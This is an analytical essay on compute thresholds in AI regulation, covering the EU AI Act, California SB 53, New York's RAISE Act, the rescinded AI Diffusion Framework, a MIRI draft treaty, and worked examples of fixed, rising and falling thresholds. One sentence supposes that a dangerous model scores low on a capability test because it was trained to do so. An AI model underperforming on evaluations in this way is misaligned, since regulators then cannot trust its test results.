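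The EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a given amount of that compute can improve a model much more than the same amount spent on pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like an unimproved model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

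They expected in 2024 that such gains would not let a model skip whole generations of larger training runs. OpenAI's 2025 models cast some doubt on that expectation. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had apparently found reinforcement learning a better use of compute than a larger pre-training run.

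This is only one case, and Epoch AI expected later models to need larger training runs again. The EU threshold still covered GPT-5, which almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But the case shows that a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

Developers and users can also improve a model's results after training, without adding to its training compute, by using more compute each time they run it. They can let it reason at length before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one solution 88% of the time.

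*Beyond Training*, a review published in September 2026, compared the existing rules and found that all of them start from training compute and none attaches a duty to compute used at run time. This omission is less serious for a model above the threshold, whose developer can test it with many attempts and long reasoning, than for a model below it, for which the law may require no such test.

Unlike training compute, users pay for run-time compute again with every problem, and twenty attempts cost twenty times as much as one. That hardly matters to someone who needs a single answer, such as one way into a company's network, but it limits large-scale use by people with small budgets.

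### The dispute over compute as a measure

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, is the best-known critic of these thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number.

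Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's own Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, she found that a growing number of large models scored lower than the best model with under 13 billion parameters.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem for compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama-3 took 7.2 × 10²³. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much compute, although it has more than 22 times as many parameters. Llama-3 still performed better with less compute, so her point holds, but in a weaker form.

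Hooker also objects that lawmakers were guarding against future models while neglecting the harm that existing ones cause. No model in use met the American threshold when she wrote, but two had passed it by the following April, which weakens that part of her argument. Her complaint that the rules don't define FLOP precisely enough has held up better, because distillation and reinforcement learning make it harder to decide which computation to count.

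Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but think it should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities, not its compute, would then determine which safety measures the developer must take. They compare this to pollution control, where American regulators carry out a full ecological assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

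They also compare compute with the alternatives. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but they are expensive, small changes in wording can alter the results, and nobody can run them before the model exists. Another option is "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They advise regulators against it because there is no agreed way to measure that gain. Estimates published since then support their caution, because over two years the same run would count for 9 times as much at a g of 3, 36 times as much at 6 and 3,600 times as much at 60.

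The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hooker wants an index that combines several measures, and Heim and Koessler accept that other measures should supplement compute. *Beyond Training* criticises the thresholds for ignoring run-time compute but still considers them useful for an early check.

Using a threshold as a first filter, however, deals with only one of the two errors. A closer look can correct the mistake when the filter flags a harmless model, but nobody takes a closer look at a dangerous model that the filter misses. Better algorithms cause mostly this second kind of error, so the argument for a first filter is weakest where the thresholds are losing their effectiveness fastest.

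The Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ addresses this gap directly, but only if someone notices the model. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the gap without closing it. In it, the Legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) examined lowering the thresholds as a remedy. It estimated the compute that several harmful campaigns would need and compared it with the compute needed for ordinary work, such as transcribing calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. The ranges overlapped so much that a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt many businesses and universities.

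That finding counts more against controls on access to compute than against the AI laws. Both the EU and California cover only general-purpose models, so the developer of a spam filter has no duties under these thresholds, however much compute it used. The difficulty remains for general-purpose models. To keep up with a tenfold gain in efficiency, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, and at the projected prices for late 2026 a training run of that size would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. Many start-ups and some university departments could afford that, and any that trained such a model would have to notify the Commission and either meet the duties or argue for an exemption.

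## Rules for revising compute thresholds

The European Commission has the power to raise or lower the EU's compute threshold. In California and New York, the threshold is part of a statute, so the legislature would normally have to amend the statute to change it. None of the three jurisdictions appears to have changed its FLOP figure by October 2026.

### The Commission's duty to update

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change a detail of a law without a new law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as a statutory duty. But "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission's judgement, so proving that the Commission was late would probably be hard.

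The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) leans towards raising it, since it says updates are meant to keep singling out "the most advanced models". It also mentions adding thresholds, which could ease the conflict between the two reasons. For instance, the Commission could attach light duties to 10²⁴ FLOP and the full ones to 10²⁶.

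Once the Commission adopts a change, Article 97 of the Act gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that to six. This is faster than most of the NSG changes, but Article 51 sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 51, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

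The Commission can also correct mistakes one model at a time, by designating a model below the threshold or accepting an objection from the provider of a model above it. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include how many users the model has, how well it scales and which tools it can use.

Deciding on models individually is more precise than setting a new threshold, and it doesn't affect other companies. But it works better for a few unusual models than for the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. User numbers are also available only after a model's release, which is late for such a decision.

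### California and New York

In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to make them. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the department must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that these cover the definitions of both a frontier model and a large developer. The department could therefore recommend changing the $500 million revenue threshold while leaving the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as it is.

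The department must consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Orrick presents the review as an answer to "scope creep", the growing number of developers above a fixed threshold. Concern about covering too many developers would be a reason to raise the threshold, while the legislature's finding about dangerous models from smaller companies would be a reason to lower it.

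The yearly review may not lead to yearly changes in the law, because the legislature may ignore the recommendations. Acting on them would also take time. The California Legislature received SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September. If a bill based on the first recommendations moved at the same pace, the governor would sign it in September 2027, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds in the year between the recommendation and the new law.

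New York has amended its RAISE Act once, but it kept the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The amendments came three months after the act, which is very quick for a legislature. It probably helped that the governor wanted the changes and that no company had started to comply yet.

### The threshold that was meant to move

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 contained a threshold that would have moved without any decision by officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new export control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. The threshold started at 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*,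 the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

Models with published weights were exempt because American export rules do not cover published technology. The framework also exempted closed models that were behind the best published one, but law firms describe that comparison differently. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says a closed model is exempt if it took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says it is exempt if it is "less powerful".

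The difference would matter for an efficient model. Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains a better closed model with 1.5 × 10²⁶. The company needs no licence if the test counts operations, but it does need one if the test compares performance. Counting operations fits better with the bureau's choice of proxy. On that reading:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations used for the most advanced published model

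If someone had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would have risen to 4 × 10²⁶. The limit on extra training for closed models built from published weights would also have risen, to 10²⁶. The National Law Review reports that such a model was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher.

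The rule expresses foreign availability as a formula. A buyer abroad can download the published model, so withholding a weaker closed model achieves little. Goodman and colleagues had used the same reasoning for the lower bound of a computer limit, but they expected officials to estimate that bound. Under this rule, any developer, including a Chinese one that the controls were meant to hold back, could move the threshold by publishing a large model.

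The formula could only relax the control, and it did not account for differences in training efficiency. A published model trained with 10²⁵ operations might match a closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The argument for relaxing controls on capabilities that are already available would then fully apply, but the threshold would stay at 10²⁶.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The compliance date was 15 May 2025, but that month Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told his staff not to enforce the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* calls this a rescission in its title, although the step it describes is an instruction to officials. Because the rule was never applied, there is no record of how a moving threshold works in practice.

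### A draft treaty with much lower limits

Proposals for an international agreement range from early notice of large training runs to a single joint project that would replace the competing laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is one of the most detailed and includes the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The team wants to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

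| Training run | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned, with the same exceptions |

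The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, which only imposes duties on those who cross it. The ban would have made DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes and because algorithms may improve before a treaty takes effect.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Running efficiently, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small private cluster could reach the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned range.

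The team looked for a precedent in arms control or export control for each of these limits. They cite CoCom and the NSG for restrictions on selling chips and chip-making equipment. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, for a numerical cap. They claim only that such precedents show a measure is feasible, which is a fair way to use them. But a cap on explosive yield goes out of date more slowly than a cap on FLOP, because 150 kilotons does as much damage today as it did in 1974, while a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model every year.

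### When the members disagree

The draft gives two bodies the power to change the limits. A technical body proposes changes and can test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, oversees the technical body. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the council itself acts only by consensus.

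In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Suppose researchers discover a training method that cuts the compute required by a factor of 7.2, the gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The head of the technical body lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If Washington approves the change but Beijing does not, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days, and a legal run can then produce a model that would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the discovery.

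Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it stops governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. The rule does protect the number itself, but if algorithms improve, an unchanged number permits more capable models each year. A deadlock then favours whichever government wants looser limits. The NSG has the same consensus rule but mostly avoids this problem, because the drive speed a centrifuge needs does not fall each year.

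A deadlock would also be more dangerous under the draft treaty than in the NSG. The draft treats an unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it allows members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A government that leaves the treaty must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Disagreement over whether the limit should be 10²⁴ or 10²³ could therefore lead to a dispute about whether an attack on a data centre is lawful. Other governments could raise such disputes earlier, at review conferences held every three years, but only the council could settle them.

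### Stopping the algorithms instead

To stop the progress that makes revisions necessary, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Training runs in the monitored range may use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

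The case for this rests on efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ run after two years. Sixteen H100s could finish the smaller run in about 81 days, compared with two years for the original. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

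They describe restrictions on research as controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that such restrictions are feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these staff, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

This would probably reveal a large secret project. It would be much less likely to reveal three people with a new idea and ordinary computers, and the team concedes that small efforts are harder to detect. One of the team's precedents is also discouraging, because the United States stopped using arms export rules to restrict the private development and use of cryptography in 1996. A research ban would slow the erosion of the FLOP limits, perhaps greatly, but governments would still need a way to lower the limits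 when someone makes progress anyway.

### Four designs and five training runs

Five hypothetical training runs, one a year, show how different rules would perform. Suppose the feared capability is breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Training a general model that can do this takes 10²⁶ FLOP in year 1, and algorithmic efficiency then triples every year.

| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Feared capability |
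|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading laboratory's general model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2 | Assistant trained mostly on customer calls | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 | Translation model | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 4 | Start-up's general model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 5 | Small model distilled from a larger one | 8 × 10²³ | Yes |

Four governments each regulate these models under a different rule:

- The fixed threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP.
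- The rising threshold is half the compute of the world's largest run. That run doubles every year, so the threshold goes from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ by year 5.
- The falling threshold starts at 10²⁶ and drops to a third each year, reaching 1.2 × 10²⁴ in year 5.
- The filter requires a capability test for every model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and only models that fail the test have further duties.

If the capability tests are always right, the results are:

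| Year | Fixed | Rising | Falling | Filter and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 2 | Rightly free | Rightly free | False alarm | Tested and cleared |
| 3 | False alarm | Rightly free | False alarm | Tested and cleared |
| 4 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 5 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The rising threshold causes no false alarms, but it misses two of the three dangerous models. It would also exempt a general model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in year 5, even though that run is five times as large as the dangerous one in year 1 and uses better methods. A rising threshold makes sense for a law about whichever models are newest, which is close to the EU's definition, but little sense for a law about a particular danger, because the danger doesn't shrink when someone else trains a larger model.

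The falling threshold catches one more dangerous model but also causes the most false alarms. The example assumes that the government knew the true rate, but researchers dispute that rate, and the threshold's performance depends on the estimate used. The next table shows how the same rule would treat the same five models under other published estimates.

| Assumed annual gain | Threshold in year 5 (FLOP) | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
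|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 6 times | 7.7 × 10²² | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| 60 times | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3 of 3 | 2 |

If the threshold falls by a factor of 1.8 a year, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, it covers no more of the five models than a fixed threshold does. If it falls sixfold a year, it covers all five, but it would also cover ordinary users, whom this test leaves out. A training run at that threshold, 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, would cost roughly $23,000 to $46,000 at the prices projected for late 2026, which a small company or a research group could afford. If the threshold falls sixtyfold a year, a single H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would cross it in five and a half hours.

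The filter does best in this example, but it needs many tests. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, while Kumar and Manning found about two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. A government using the filter would therefore have had to arrange 25 to 50 times as many tests as one using the fixed threshold. Real tests can also give wrong results. If the start-up's model scored low on its test in year 4, by accident or because someone had trained it to, the filter would catch only one dangerous model, the same as the fixed threshold.

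A capability test also comes after training, which is acceptable for a law about releasing models but too late for a treaty against creating them. Scher and colleagues therefore limit FLOP, although they would prefer to limit capabilities. A filter set at 10²⁴ FLOP becomes outdated too. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for the feared capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. After that, even ordinary general models with the capability could fall below the filter.

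### Formulas, judgement and deadlock

The main argument for using judgement rather than a formula is that an official can notice when an efficiency estimate has become implausible. The usual objection is that judgement invites lobbying. Developers just above a threshold know what they would gain from raising it, while the people who would benefit from lowering it are scattered and mostly unaware of it. The United States relied on the industry's own unreliable list of suppliers when it raised its computer limit in 2002, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

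In the EU, California and the draft treaty, the old threshold stays if nobody acts, so delay doesn't require lobbying. The Diffusion Framework, by contrast, would have raised its threshold automatically. A legislature could choose a different default, such as a threshold that halves each year unless the responsible agency publishes reasons to stop it. Officials could still correct a bad formula, but a company that wanted to keep the old number would have to persuade them to act. The treaty equivalent would be an emergency reduction, ordered by an international official, that stands until both governments vote to reverse it. Neither government could then block the reduction alone, but Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to give an official so much power.

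A moving threshold also needs a rule for runs already under way. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ could end up above it if the threshold fell to 5 × 10²⁴ halfway through. Applying the threshold in force on the day training begins would solve this, but would give developers a reason to start large runs shortly before each reduction.
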